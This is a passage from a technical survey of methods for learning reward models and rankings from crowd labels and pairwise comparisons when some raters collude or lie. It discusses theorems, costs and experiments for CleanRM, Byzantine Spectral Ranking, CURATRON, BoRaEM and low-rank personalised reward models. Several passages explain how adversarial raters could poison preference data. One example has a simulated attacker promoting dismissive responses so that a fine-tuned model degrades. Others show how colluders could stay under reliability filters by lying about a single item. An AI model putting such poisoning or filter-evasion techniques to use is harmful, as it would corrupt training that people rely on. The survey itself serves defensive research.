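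Zeng and Shen measure labelling overhead, the number of crowd labels divided by the number needed if every label were correct. They prove that for a fixed fraction α of honest raters, the overhead stays constant however accurate the rule has to be, but it grows roughly as 1/α³ as α shrinks.

Comparisons can replace most of these labels. Raters judge which of two items is more likely to be a yes, and the algorithm sorts the items by their answers and finds the cutoff by binary search. For 1,000 sorted items, only about ten need a yes-or-no label, each from a panel of raters. Zeng and Shen prove that the labelling overhead tends to zero as the required accuracy increases, while the overhead for comparisons stays constant. The number of trusted answers also stays constant. The total number of questions does not fall, so the benefit depends on comparisons being easier to answer. In one of their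 examples, junior doctors can say which of two patients is sicker, but only specialists can decide who needs intensive care.

The theorem requires honest raters to have an error rate below α/16 for labels, with a similar limit for comparisons. At α = 1/3, the label limit is about 2%. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a rater is this consistent only when comparing items whose scores differ by at least 3.85. The result therefore suits questions with clear answers much better than close matters of taste.

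### Training a reward model with a few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies trusted labels to reward models. It uses yes-or-no feedback on single responses, such as likes, and assumes that some responses are more likely to be mislabeled than others. For a response x, let a be the chance that x gets a negative label if it is good, and b the chance that it gets a positive label if it is bad. Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine these rates, so the method also uses a small clean set to estimate them.

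A neural network estimates a and b for each response, and the method uses them to infer the likely true preferences from the noisy labels. It then compares the result with the clean set using optimal transport, which measures how much one set of data points must change to match another. This distance increases when a preference changes or when a point moves to a dissimilar response. Training the network to reduce the distance makes the recovered preferences resemble the clean labels on similar responses.

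The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the penalties it would receive under a positive and a negative label, the corrected penalties are

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-b)\ell_1-a\ell_0}{1-a-b}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde\ell_0=\frac{(1-a)\ell_0-b\ell_1}{1-a-b}$$

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a good response gets a positive label 80% of the time. Weighting the two corrected penalties by 0.8 and 0.2 gives exactly ℓ₁, the penalty under the true label. The errors cancel on average if the estimated rates are right and a + b is below 1.

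Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated responses, UltraFeedback draws on about 64,000 prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues with safety labels. They kept 5% of the training labels clean (fewer than 2,000 for HelpSteer) and flipped some of the rest. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

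| Method | Clean labels used | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | no | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), was the best method without clean labels, and TrainRef was the best earlier method with them. Most of the improvement over uncorrected training did not require clean labels. CleanRM's R² was 0.025 to 0.057 higher than SelectiveRM's. CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though other methods had lower absolute errors.

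The better reward model also produced a safer language model. When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.665 without correction, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM.

The experimenters flipped these labels at random, with a probability that varied by response, so the noise was not adversarial. The noise model could still cover some real attacks. Suppose each response gets one label from a randomly assigned rater, and a fifth of the raters lie about one topic. Then a and b are both 0.2 on that topic, and the correction applies. If half of the raters lie, a + b reaches 1 and the formula fails, which is the same one-half limit as before.

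Two weaknesses would remain. If the colluders target only 20 responses, a clean set of 5% contains about one of them, which is little evidence for estimating a and b on those responses. Users of a public product also choose which responses to like, so colluders could concentrate on those 20 and push a + b above 1 even if they are a small share of all users.

### Whose labels count as trusted?

Preferences have no reference answer that the organiser can look up, as there is for the capital of Pennsylvania. Charikar and colleagues define trusted data as coming from the same distribution as the honest data, so whoever selects the trusted raters also decides who counts as honest. The mathematics is the same if groups A, B and C are all sincere but value different things. If the trusted labels come from group A, then A's preferences become the correct answer and the other two groups are treated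 as adversaries.

Meister and Valiant present this as a useful feature. In their example, a company wants to know what full-time students like, but its large customer survey did not record who was a student. The company hires some students to rate a few products and uses their answers to extract the students' preferences from the survey. If it hired pensioners instead, it would extract the pensioners' preferences from the same data.

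The choice is easier to overlook when a paper calls one set of labels clean. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two good replies, one practical and one empathetic. They write that "neither criterion is universally dominant", yet their example treats the practical reply as the true preference and counts a vote for the empathetic one as an error. In their UltraFeedback test, the clean labels are scores from GPT-4, so the trusted source is another language model.

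An organiser who wants to keep several tastes could verify people instead of answers, for example by recruiting some raters in person and checking that they are independent of one another. Each recruit would label enough items to show which candidate on the list fits them best, and the organiser would keep every candidate that fits at least one recruit. If the honest raters form five equal groups, 21 random recruits have about a 95% chance of including someone from each. If only 1% of honest raters share a taste, the organiser would need about 300 recruits for a 95% chance of including one of them. Without such a recruit, the organiser would discard that taste along with the colluders'.

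## Do the guarantees hold for pairwise comparisons?

Most of the robustness theorems so far assume that raters give scores, but developers usually train reward models on comparisons. Suppose the 1,250 raters in the running example only say which of two items they prefer. If all the honest raters share one ranking, robust recovery is possible in principle for any adversarial share below one half. If the honest raters' tastes differ, no published theorem appears to apply.

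### What changes when an answer is a single bit

A pairwise comparison has only two possible answers, so a rater can't enter an extreme value like a million, as they could with scores. If a fifth of the answers about a pair are adversarial, they can shift the vote by at most 20 percentage points.

That can still be enough to change the result. If honest raters prefer an item with probability P, the item gets at least 0.8P of the votes. Its majority is safe only if P is above 0.625, which in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model means a score gap above 0.51. Colluders can reverse the majority on any closer pair, however many answers the organiser collects.

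Lies are also harder to spot. Honest raters sometimes choose the worse item, so either answer to a comparison is plausible, and lying shows only over many answers from the same person. A rater who reverses every preference is as consistent as an honest one. In a table of personal preferences this rater does no harm, because the reversed column is −1 times an honest column and fits the same tastes. But if the organiser wants a single ranking, every vote from this rater pushes the ranking in the wrong direction.

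The link between scores and answers is also nonlinear, so false votes do not simply add an error to the scores. Suppose three items have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a fifth of the voters always choose the worse item. The pooled votes imply a gap of 0.34 between neighbouring items and a gap of 0.87 between the first and the last. The two smaller gaps add up to only 0.68, so no set of scores fits these votes.

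With 1,000 items, there are 499,500 possible pairwise comparisons. According to *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), having so many possible comparisons makes it harder to design algorithms that learn individual preferences.

### One ranking for everyone

In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) study how an organiser can build one shared ranking from voters' pairwise comparisons when some voters are adversarial ("Byzantine"). Honest voters all follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model with the same scores. Byzantine voters know those scores and the honest votes. The organiser decides in advance which voters compare which items.

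#### Why Rank Centrality fails

Rank Centrality, a standard method for honest voters, uses a random walk over the items. Each step picks a random opponent of the current item and moves to it with probability equal to the opponent's share of the votes between the two. The walk spends more time on better items. With honest votes, the time spent on item i is proportional to its weight, e^(s_i), because at those proportions the flow between any two items is equal in both directions.

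Datar and colleagues prove that a simple attack defeats this method. Every Byzantine voter chooses the worse item in each pair, without needing to know which pairs the organiser selected or how anyone else voted. For some sets of weights, the relative error then stays above a constant multiple of the share of voters who are Byzantine, however many votes the organiser collects.

The constant in the theorem is tiny, but adversarial voters can do a lot of damage. Suppose half of the items have weight 3 and the other half have weight 1. When honest voters compare an item from each half, they choose the better one 75% of the time. If a fifth of the voters always choose the worse one, the better item's share falls to 60%, and the method estimates a weight ratio of 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. If a third of the voters do this, the method estimates equal weights for the two halves.

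#### How the filter works

Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious voters before the random walk. For each item, the organiser picks k voters at random and asks all of them to compare it with the same set of opponents. The organiser can then detect odd behaviour from a voter's set of answers about that item, which is hard to do from a single answer.

The algorithm tries every pattern of plus and minus signs on the answers. For each pattern, it adds up each voter's signed answers and finds the median total over all k voters. Honest voters' totals mostly lie close to the median because their random errors tend to cancel. If unusually many voters are far from the median, the algorithm removes those voters. Colluders who want to distort an item's result must push some of its comparisons in a consistent direction, and one of the sign patterns matches that direction.

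The filter keeps voters with strange answers unless many others deviate in the same way, because a few such voters cannot move the walker much. It doesn't try to identify every dishonest voter. Datar and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a voter who lies about one item may give useful answers about others.

The median stays close to the honest total as long as most of the chosen voters are honest, so the method can tolerate any adversarial share below one half. At one half or above, no method works for all sets of scores, because the Byzantine voters can imitate honest voters with a different ranking. This matches the limit of 1/(r + 1) on the adversarial share for scores, with r = 1 because all honest voters share one ranking.

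#### What it costs

If the organiser picks pairs at random, the number of pairs must be of order m log m, or some items will have no comparisons at all. With honest voters, Rank Centrality needs only a constant number of votes on each pair, so the total is of order m log m. The robust method needs order log m votes on each pair:

$$\underbrace{m\log m}_{\text{pairs}}\times\underbrace{\log m}_{\text{votes per pair}}=m\log^2 m$$

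Ignoring constant factors, these totals are about 6,900 and 47,700 for 1,000 items, so robustness requires about seven times as many labels. Datar and colleagues leave open whether fewer than log m votes per pair could be enough.

The constants are much less favourable. If D is the largest number of opponents that any item has, the main theorem requires

$$k\ge\frac{18D}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

In the running example ε is 0.2, so k must be at least 50D. The theorem also requires D, the average number of opponents per item, to be at least 69, so each pair needs about 3,450 voters. The example has only 1,250 raters, and asking them again would not help because the model assumes they would repeat their answers. The requirement on k rises steeply as ε approaches one half, reaching 1,800D at ε = 0.45.

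The full algorithm is also too slow, since 69 opponents allow about 6 × 10²⁰ sign patterns. A faster version splits the opponents into groups of about ten, each with roughly a thousand patterns, and needs about 730 voters per pair. For the roughly 34,500 pairs in the running example, that is about 25 million comparisons, or about 20,000 per rater.

Even this would not guarantee a useful ranking. For 1,000 items, the theorem's bound on the relative error is above 250, whereas giving every item the same weight would have an error below 1. The filter would also never remove anyone with these settings, because a voter's total over ten answers would have to differ from the median by about 29, and it cannot differ by more than 10. Datar and colleagues acknowledge that, with the proof's settings, the filter has an effect only with more than 10²¹ items.

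They therefore used looser thresholds in their experiments. With 200 items and 100 votes on each selected pair, about a million comparisons in all, the fast version had roughly half the error of Rank Centrality when the Byzantine voters all followed one random order. Of the four attacks they tried, this one damaged the new method most. When 30% of the voters always chose the worse item, the ranking from Rank Centrality had almost no correlation with the true one. In a test based on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the robust method was better in most cases, but the ranking improved only slightly. These results support the idea behind the filter, but the guarantee still doesn't cover the looser thresholds.

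### Cleaning up a table of comparisons

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies robust low-rank recovery to preference data for language models. Its table has a row and a column for every response, and each entry is the log-odds that the row's response beats the column's. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the entry in row i and column j equals s_i − s_j, the difference between the two responses' scores. Every column is therefore the same list of scores minus a constant, so the table has rank 2.

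The method first builds a table of the log-odds of the votes on each pair. It then splits the table into a rank-2 part and a sparse part that contains the corrupted entries. Finally, it ranks each response by how many others it beats in the cleaned table. If some pairs have no votes, a completion step fills them in first.

This approach treats adversarial behaviour as entry corruption instead of column corruption. With every pair compared, the guarantee allows any pattern of false entries as long as the number in each row and column is below

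$$\frac{m}{512\,\mu r}$$

Nguyen and colleagues write μ² where this report writes μ. At rank 2 and μ = 1, the limit is about 0.1% of a response's comparisons, or less than one comparison when there are 1,000 responses. Evenly spaced scores give μ = 2, which halves the limit. Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, μ grows with the number of responses, and the limit stays below one corrupted pair per response however many responses there are. But that formula is far too pessimistic for evenly spaced scores.

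The bigger problem is that the method needs most pairs to be free of adversarial votes. When the organiser assigns pairs at random, those votes are spread across all the pairs. If each pair gets ten answers and a fifth of all answers are adversarial, about 89% of pairs have at least one adversarial vote. With one answer per pair, 20% of the entries are adversarial, about 200 times the limit. For 1,000 responses, the theorem also requires billions of comparisons of every pair, and with that many, practically no pair would be free of adversarial votes.

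Datar and colleagues criticise an earlier ranking method for making the same assumption, that some pairs are fully compromised and the rest are clean. They calculate that the share of adversarial voters the method could tolerate would shrink towards zero as the number of items grows. The assumption is more realistic if colluders choose which pairs they compare and all attack the same few.

When some pairs are missing, the guarantee is even narrower. It requires each corruption to be smaller than roughly the smallest gap between two scores divided by the number of responses. A fifth of the voters can shift a vote by up to 0.2, far above this limit.

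#### Experiments on language-model responses

The method did much better in tests than in theory. Nguyen and colleagues took 15 responses to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii and used GPT-4 Turbo's ranking of them as the correct ranking. They then deleted or corrupted some of the 105 pairwise comparisons at random.

| Comparisons missing | Comparisons corrupted | Error without dummies | Error with dummies |
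|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | about 1% | not stated |
| 0% | 40% | not stated | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | not stated | about 2% |

The dummies are 15 artificial responses, such as blank or repetitive text, that are known to be worse than all the real ones. They add many comparisons with certain results, which are in effect free trusted labels and make the low-rank pattern easier to find. These tests corrupted random pairs, however, so they provide little evidence about colluders who plan their false votes together.

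In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested a deliberate attack. They used responses from up to 34 models to each of 80 prompts, rated by GPT-4 instead of people. The simulated attacker added five dismissive responses to each prompt, such as a refusal to waste time on the question, and changed comparisons so that these responses ranked highest. The researchers then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on each version of the data using direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

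| Training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 170 |
| Recovered | 10.84% | 1,718 |

The model trained on corrupted data mostly produced short, dismissive answers, and the repair prevented this. A perfect repair would only restore the original data, so the higher win rate after the repair may reflect variation between training runs. The attack was also easy to detect because it raised the rank of the table for every prompt.

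A rank-2 table allows only one shared ranking. If raters sincerely disagree, the pooled votes may not fit any rank-2 table, and the method may treat a minority's preferences as corruption. Nguyen and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that the organiser review the entries the method changes.

### Giving each rater a reliability score

Another approach keeps track of who gave each answer. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater j a reliability b_j between −1 and 1. The chance that this rater prefers item i to item l is

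$$P_j(i\succ l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b_j(s_i-s_l)}}$$

A rater with reliability 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry-Luce model, one with reliability 0 answers at random, and one with reliability −1 consistently prefers the worse item. The table of products b_j s_i has rank 1, so this is the simplest low-rank preference model, in which all raters share one taste and differ only in the weight they give it.

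Their algorithm, BoRaEM, alternates between estimating the reliabilities and the scores. To update a rater's reliability, it subtracts the score of the rejected item from the score of the chosen item in each of the rater's comparisons, then adds up the differences. The total is positive for a rater who usually picks the better item, near zero for one who picks at random, and negative for one who usually picks the worse item. The rescaled total is the new reliability. The algorithm then recalculates the scores, giving more weight to answers from raters whose reliability is far from zero and reversing the answers of those with negative reliability.

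Shejole and colleagues prove that each round of the algorithm comes close to the best solution of that round's problem, and that the algorithm converges to a point where small changes no longer improve the fit. The proof requires at least on the order of raters times items comparisons. In the running example, that is 1.25 million before constants, or 1,000 per rater, so the theorem does not show that pooling raters reduces the number of comparisons needed. The proof also assumes that every rater follows the formula, so it does not cover arbitrary adversaries.

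BoRaEM helped only slightly on real data with few bad raters. In 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looked older, it ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, BoRaEM reached 69.59%, the plain model 68.04%, and an older reliability method 70.02%.

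The difference was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data. These spammers answered at random, favoured one side of the screen or gave reversed answers. As their share rose to 44%, BoRaEM and two similar methods stayed accurate, while methods without reliability scores became much less accurate.

#### Choosing between two opposite answers

Reversing the scores and the reliabilities together leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. In the running example, the votes fit equally well whether 1,000 raters are honest and 250 reverse their answers or the 250 are honest and the 1,000 reverse theirs, so the organiser has to assume that most raters are reliable.

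Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues study how a learning algorithm can apply this assumption in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026). They train a neural reward model on comparisons of simulated robot behaviour and learn a signed trust value for each expert. If the reward model starts at zero and all experts start with equal trust, the first update follows the majority, and later updates raise trust in the experts who agree with that majority. If the model starts with large random rewards, it may settle on the wrong direction before it has learned from any expert.

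The starting point made a large difference in 200 simulated runs of each kind:

| Experts | Correct direction, zero start | Correct direction, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The last row shows that the zero start follows the majority even when the majority is wrong. With ten experts, it found the correct direction in about 99% of runs whenever reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones.

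A consistently reversed expert can even be useful, because the algorithm can invert reversed answers but can learn nothing from random ones. In a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons and five experts, two of them reliable, the final reward was 533 when the other three were two random experts and one reversed expert, and 263 when all three were random.

#### What one number cannot describe

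A single reliability score works for raters who behave the same way on every question, but not for raters whose honesty depends on the items.

| Rater's behaviour | Likely reliability | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | near 0 | ignores the answers |
| Always picks the item on the left, in random order | near 0 | ignores the answers |
| Always reverses the true preference | near −1 | turns the answers round |
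| Reverses some answers at random | between −1 and 1 | reduces their influence |
| Lies only about item X | near 1 | trusts the lies |
| Sincerely has the opposite taste | below 0 | turns sincere answers round |

If the organiser assigns pairs at random, about one comparison in 500 includes item X. A colluder who lies only about X is therefore honest in 99.8% of comparisons and looks highly reliable. If all 250 adversarial raters vote against X, its share of the votes against an equally good opponent drops from 50% to 40%, which lowers its apparent score by about 0.4. Colluders who answer the other comparisons very carefully could gain more influence than the average honest rater.

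The filter in Byzantine Spectral Ranking is better suited to this attack because it examines each voter's answers about one item at a time. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) analyses a crowd of "faithful" and "adversarial" voters, but its theory does not cover this attack because, as Datar and colleagues note, it assumes that the adversarial voters' preferences are exactly the opposite of the faithful voters'.

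A separate problem is that the method can reverse the votes of sincere raters with minority tastes. In the accuracy-and-brevity table, Ana and Carla disagree on five of the six possible comparisons. If most raters share Ana's taste, the method assigns Carla a negative reliability and counts her vote for answer 1, the brief one, as a vote against it.

### The missing theorem for individual preferences

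Predicting each honest rater's own preferences requires a model that allows for several tastes. Park and colleagues showed that pooling data across raters reduces the number of comparisons needed when everyone is honest. Chen and colleagues worked with scores, with one column per rater, and showed that the honest columns can be recovered when a limited number of other columns are arbitrary. No published theorem appears to combine these two results.

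It is easy to write down a method that might work. As in Manipulator Pursuit, let L be the low-rank table and C the table of corrections for adversarial raters. For each comparison t, let z_t be the chosen item's score minus the rejected item's score, both taken from the rater's column of L + C. The organiser could then solve

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_t\log\left(1+e^{-z_t}\right)+\lambda_1\|L\|_*+\lambda_2\sum_j\|C_j\|$$

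The first term is the usual penalty for answers that the scores make unlikely. Davenport and colleagues use a similar penalty for one-bit answers from honest raters. The whole problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. However, nobody appears to have proved that the solution is close to the honest raters' preferences.

The missing step concerns how errors in L and C offset each other. In the scalar proof, L and C must add up to the recorded score in every labelled cell. C can therefore account for any false column completely, and any error in L must exactly cancel an error in C in each labelled cell. The proof then only has to show that a low-rank error cannot be confined to a few columns.

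Pairwise comparisons don't record a score for any cell. An adversarial rater can prefer item 1 to item 2, item 2 to item 3, and item 3 to item 1. No column of scores can explain all three answers, so C cannot account for everything the rater reports. Honest columns of L can also change without contradicting any answer, because the model allows either answer to every comparison. Instead of exact cancellation, a proof would need an inequality showing that any large error in the honest columns worsens the fit to honest answers by more than it could improve the fit to adversarial ones.

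Klopp and colleagues handle noisy scores with corrupted columns, so noise alone is not the obstacle to extending the guarantees to comparisons. But they use squared error, which has the same curvature everywhere. The penalty for comparisons becomes almost flat when the gap between two fitted scores is large and agrees with the rater's answer, and adversarial raters can choose answers that push the gaps in their own columns to extremes. Capping the scores would limit this, so the theorem for comparisons may be true but unproved.

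The limits for scores also apply to comparisons. An organiser with every rater's exact scores could generate comparisons from them, so anything impossible with complete scores is also impossible with comparisons. The ceiling of one sixth on the adversarial share at rank 5 therefore still holds.

A short argument gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the organiser uses Park's method with the logarithmic penalty and ignores the possibility of adversaries. The method could choose a table with the true scores in the honest columns and zeros in the adversarial ones, which gives each adversarial answer a probability of one half and a penalty of log 2. The table it actually chooses must have a total penalty at least as low. Its total penalty on honest answers therefore exceeds that of the true scores by at most log 2 for each adversarial answer, apart from sampling error.

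If everyone answers the same number of questions, this comes to γ log 2 per honest answer, or about 0.17 in the running example. More comparisons reduce the sampling error but not this term. Guessing 50–50 has an extra penalty of only 0.11 when the true gap is 1, which is already below 0.17, but 0.37 when honest raters choose the better item 90% of the time. The guarantee is therefore informative only when preferences are strong. It is an inference from Park's approach, not a published theorem.

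#### The nearest published results

The closest theorem comes from multi-task learning, which fits many related models together. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, assume that the uncontaminated tasks' parameters lie in or near a shared r-dimensional space, while the other tasks can be arbitrary. If each rater is a task, this is a low-rank preference model with adversarial raters. They prove their results for numerical answers, then extend them to generalised linear models, which include the Bradley-Terry-Luce model of pairwise comparisons.

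For a fixed list of items, each rater has m parameters, one for each score. With ℓ answers per rater, learning each rater's scores separately gives an error of order √(m/ℓ). In the first of Tian and colleagues' two methods, the part of the error that comes from adversarial raters is of order

$$r^{3/2}\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{\ell}}$$

Pooling helps only if r^(3/2)ε is below 1. At rank 5, that means an adversarial share below about 9%, ignoring constants. At the running example's 20%, this term alone is more than twice the error of learning from each rater separately. The method avoids doing worse by using only the rater's own answers, so pooling brings no benefit.

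The main theorem also needs at least order m answers per rater. Tian and colleagues can relax this requirement for their first method, but they lose the protection against bad pooling. Even then, the adversarial part of the error becomes small only when ℓ is well above r³ε²m. The adversarial part of their lower bound is smaller, of order rε/√ℓ, and does not grow with the number of items, so a method that needs far fewer answers may exist.

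Even with enough answers, the theorem does not apply directly to a fixed list of items. It assumes that each question spreads its weight across the parameters, as a random Gaussian vector would, but a comparison between two items out of 1,000 involves only two parameters.

*Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) relaxes the assumption about how well spread the questions must be, and it covers generalised linear models with a minority of arbitrary tasks. But it assumes that the honest tasks have similar parameters, so it suits a crowd with one main taste better than a crowd with five distinct ones.

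*Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) presents a method that allows any share of adversarial tasks below 100% and performed well in experiments with up to 80%. The method first fits every task separately, then keeps every strong pattern in the results, including those the adversarial tasks create. It then uses each task's own data to determine which patterns apply to that task. Completing the running example's table with six tastes instead of five follows the same idea.

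This avoids having to decide who is honest, but the first step requires many comparisons from each rater. For 1,000 items, each rater would have to answer at least on the order of 1,000 comparisons before any pooling begins. Those answers alone give a rough estimate of all 1,000 of the rater's scores, and pooling can only refine it.

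## Do they hold for reward models that must judge new responses?

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has rated, because the language model keeps writing new ones. Theorems about a fixed list of items don't cover this. Some robust guarantees apply to models that compute a score from a response's features, and one tolerates any adversarial share below 100%. But it covers numerical ratings rather than comparisons. It also requires each rater to supply at least about as many labels as there are features, which usually means thousands. Low-rank reward models tested on real people have used as few as four labels per person.

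### Why a fixed list of responses does not work

A new response is an empty row in the rating matrix. Low-rank completion can fill that row only after at least r raters have labelled the response, because it must estimate the response's score on each of the r tastes.

No one could list every possible response in advance. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *LoRe* that language models use vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and read at least 2,048 tokens at a time. Even the smallest of these figures allow about 10^9,226 different texts.

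A reward model gets round this by computing scores from features. Let x be the vector of d numbers that represents a response to a prompt, and give rater j a weight vector w_j of the same length. The rater's score for the response is w_j · x, the sum of each feature times its weight. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model then becomes

$$P_j(x\succ x')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_j\cdot(x-x')}}$$

In the accuracy-and-brevity table, Ana's weights on the two features are 2 and 0, Ben's are 1 and 1, Carla's are 0 and 2, and Dev's are 2 and 1. If a fifth answer has accuracy 25 and brevity 30, the model predicts their scores as 50, 55, 60 and 80, respectively, before anyone has read it.

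The low-rank structure is now in the raters' weight vectors, which form a matrix with d rows and one column per rater. If every honest rater's column is a linear combination of the same r tastes, the honest raters' scores for any list of responses, old or new, also have rank at most r.

### Low-rank reward models for language models

Bose and colleagues take an existing reward model, leave it unchanged, and use the 4,096 numbers it computes for each response as features. They learn a few basis reward functions, each a weighted sum of these features, and describe each rater by non-negative weights, summing to 1, on these functions. They fit the basis functions and the raters' weights together to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. For a new rater, they keep the basis functions fixed and learn only that rater's few weights.

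In each of their tests, half of the raters trained the basis functions and the other half were newcomers.

| Raters | Comparisons per training rater | Comparisons per newcomer | Accuracy for newcomers | Accuracy of one model for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulated, very diverse | 45 | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| 40 crowd workers judging summaries | 150 | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| 1,286 people chatting with language models | 3.8 | 3.9 | 71.0% | 61.0% |

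The simulated raters were easy to predict because each comparison paired a rater's favourite of eight responses with their least favourite. The result in the last row is more impressive, because about 2,500 comparisons in total were enough to train the basis functions, even though each function has 4,096 weights. The features came from a model already trained on human preferences, so there was less left to learn.

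Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, adjust the reward model's internal parameters instead of adding a layer on top. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model by training relatively few parameters. LoRA freezes a d₁ by d₂ table of parameters and adds the product of two thin tables, the first with k columns and the second with k rows. Liu and colleagues share the first thin table across all raters and give each rater their own second table. The raters' changes, placed side by side, then form a table of rank at most k.

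In their theory, the number of comparisons needed from each of R raters is proportional to

$$k\left(\frac{d_1}{R}+d_2\right)$$

apart from a logarithm, compared with d₁d₂ for adjusting every parameter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table with k = 8 and 1,250 raters, that is about 33,000 instead of 17 million. Most of the saving comes from LoRA itself. Fitting two thin tables for each rater separately would give k(d₁ + d₂), or about 66,000, so sharing one of them can at most halve the number when the table is square.

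They tested the method on the five workers who had compared the most summaries, using 5,373 comparisons from each. A single adversarial rater would have made up a fifth of this group. With Llama-3 8B, the method correctly predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%.

Another approach predicts a rater's preferences from facts about the person, such as age and education. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) combines these facts with the response's features through a low-rank matrix. In its simulations with 20 facts, 29 features and rank 3, the matrix has 138 free parameters instead of 580. With 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons in total, the responses chosen by this method fell short of the best possible ones by less than those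 chosen by methods that ignored the low rank. The paper does not report accuracy or labels per rater.

In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), Cai, Li and colleagues also describe each rater by weights on shared basis functions, but they focus on choosing a new rater's starting weights. They use meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. Their algorithm repeatedly adapts the starting weights to a few of one rater's comparisons, tests the result on that rater's other comparisons, and adjusts the starting weights and the basis functions to improve that result. They report that this consistently predicts preferences better than earlier methods when each rater gives little feedback.

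None of these four methods assumes adversarial raters, and some of their design choices would matter if there were any:

- Bose and colleagues average the training penalty over each rater's comparisons before adding up the raters. A rater with 1,000 labels therefore has no more influence than one with ten. This limits prolific adversaries, much as trimming does, but it rewards an attacker for opening many accounts.
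- In the model of Lee and colleagues, everyone with the same age, education and so on gets the same predictions. An adversarial rater can claim to belong to whichever group they want to influence, and the method has no separate column for that rater that it could set aside.
- Cai and colleagues give more weight in training to raters whose choices are hard to predict, so that the model doesn't neglect unusual tastes. Adversarial raters who fit no shared taste are also hard to predict, so they would gain influence.

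### Each rater as a regression task

An organiser can account for adversarial raters here by using the theory of Tian and colleagues, treating each rater as a regression task with d unknown weights. The theory suits features better than a fixed list of items because the difference between two feature vectors usually involves all d weights. But it assumes that responses vary by a comparable amount in every direction of the feature space, which may be false for 4,096 features of real text.

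Of their two methods, the simpler one first fits every rater separately and shortens the longest weight vectors, to limit the influence of extreme raters. It then finds the r strongest directions in the table of weight vectors and refits each rater using only those. A last step corrects the result with the rater's own labels. Suppose that each rater gives ℓ numerical ratings and that honest weight vectors have length about 1. The error in an honest rater's weight vector is then at most of the order of

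$$\sqrt{\frac{rd}{\ell R}}+\sqrt{\frac{r}{\ell}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log R}{\ell}}+\sqrt{r\varepsilon}$$

provided that the adversarial share ε is below a small constant divided by r. The first term is the cost of learning the shared directions, and the next two are the cost of learning a rater's own weights on them. If fitting each rater alone gives a smaller error, which is of order √((d + log R)/ℓ), the last step ensures that the method does about as well as that.

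The term √(rε) comes from the adversarial raters, and more labels do not reduce it. In the running example rε is 1, so this term is as large as the honest weight vectors. If all constants are 1, fitting each rater alone with d = 4,096 and about 41,000 ratings per rater gives an error of 0.32. Pooling improves on this only if fewer than about 1.5% of raters are adversarial, a much smaller share than in the running example.

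The limit is of order 1/r because colluders can displace an honest group's preferences once they outnumber the smallest honest group. Suppose the honest raters form five groups of 200, with weight vectors at right angles to one another, and 250 colluders all submit a sixth vector of the same length. The method keeps only the five strongest directions, and a direction is stronger when more raters share it, so the colluders' direction ranks first and one honest group's direction is dropped. With equal honest groups, as here, this can happen when the colluders' share exceeds 1/(r + 1), the same ceiling as for completely filled rating tables.

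Tian and colleagues suggest that the organiser could instead find the directions by applying the convex problem behind Outlier Pursuit to the table of fitted weight vectors, but they leave this for future work. Outlier Pursuit's guarantee allowed only 14 adversarial raters in the running example. It also assumed that the columns were exact, but fitted weight vectors contain errors.

### Keeping every strong direction

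Huang and colleagues remove the competition for places by not fixing the number of directions. Their robust adaptive spectral method also begins by fitting each rater separately and placing the weight vectors side by side in a table, which it divides by √R. It then splits the table into directions and keeps every direction whose strength is above a threshold. In their experiments the threshold was

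$$2.5\sqrt{\frac{d+R}{\ell R}}$$

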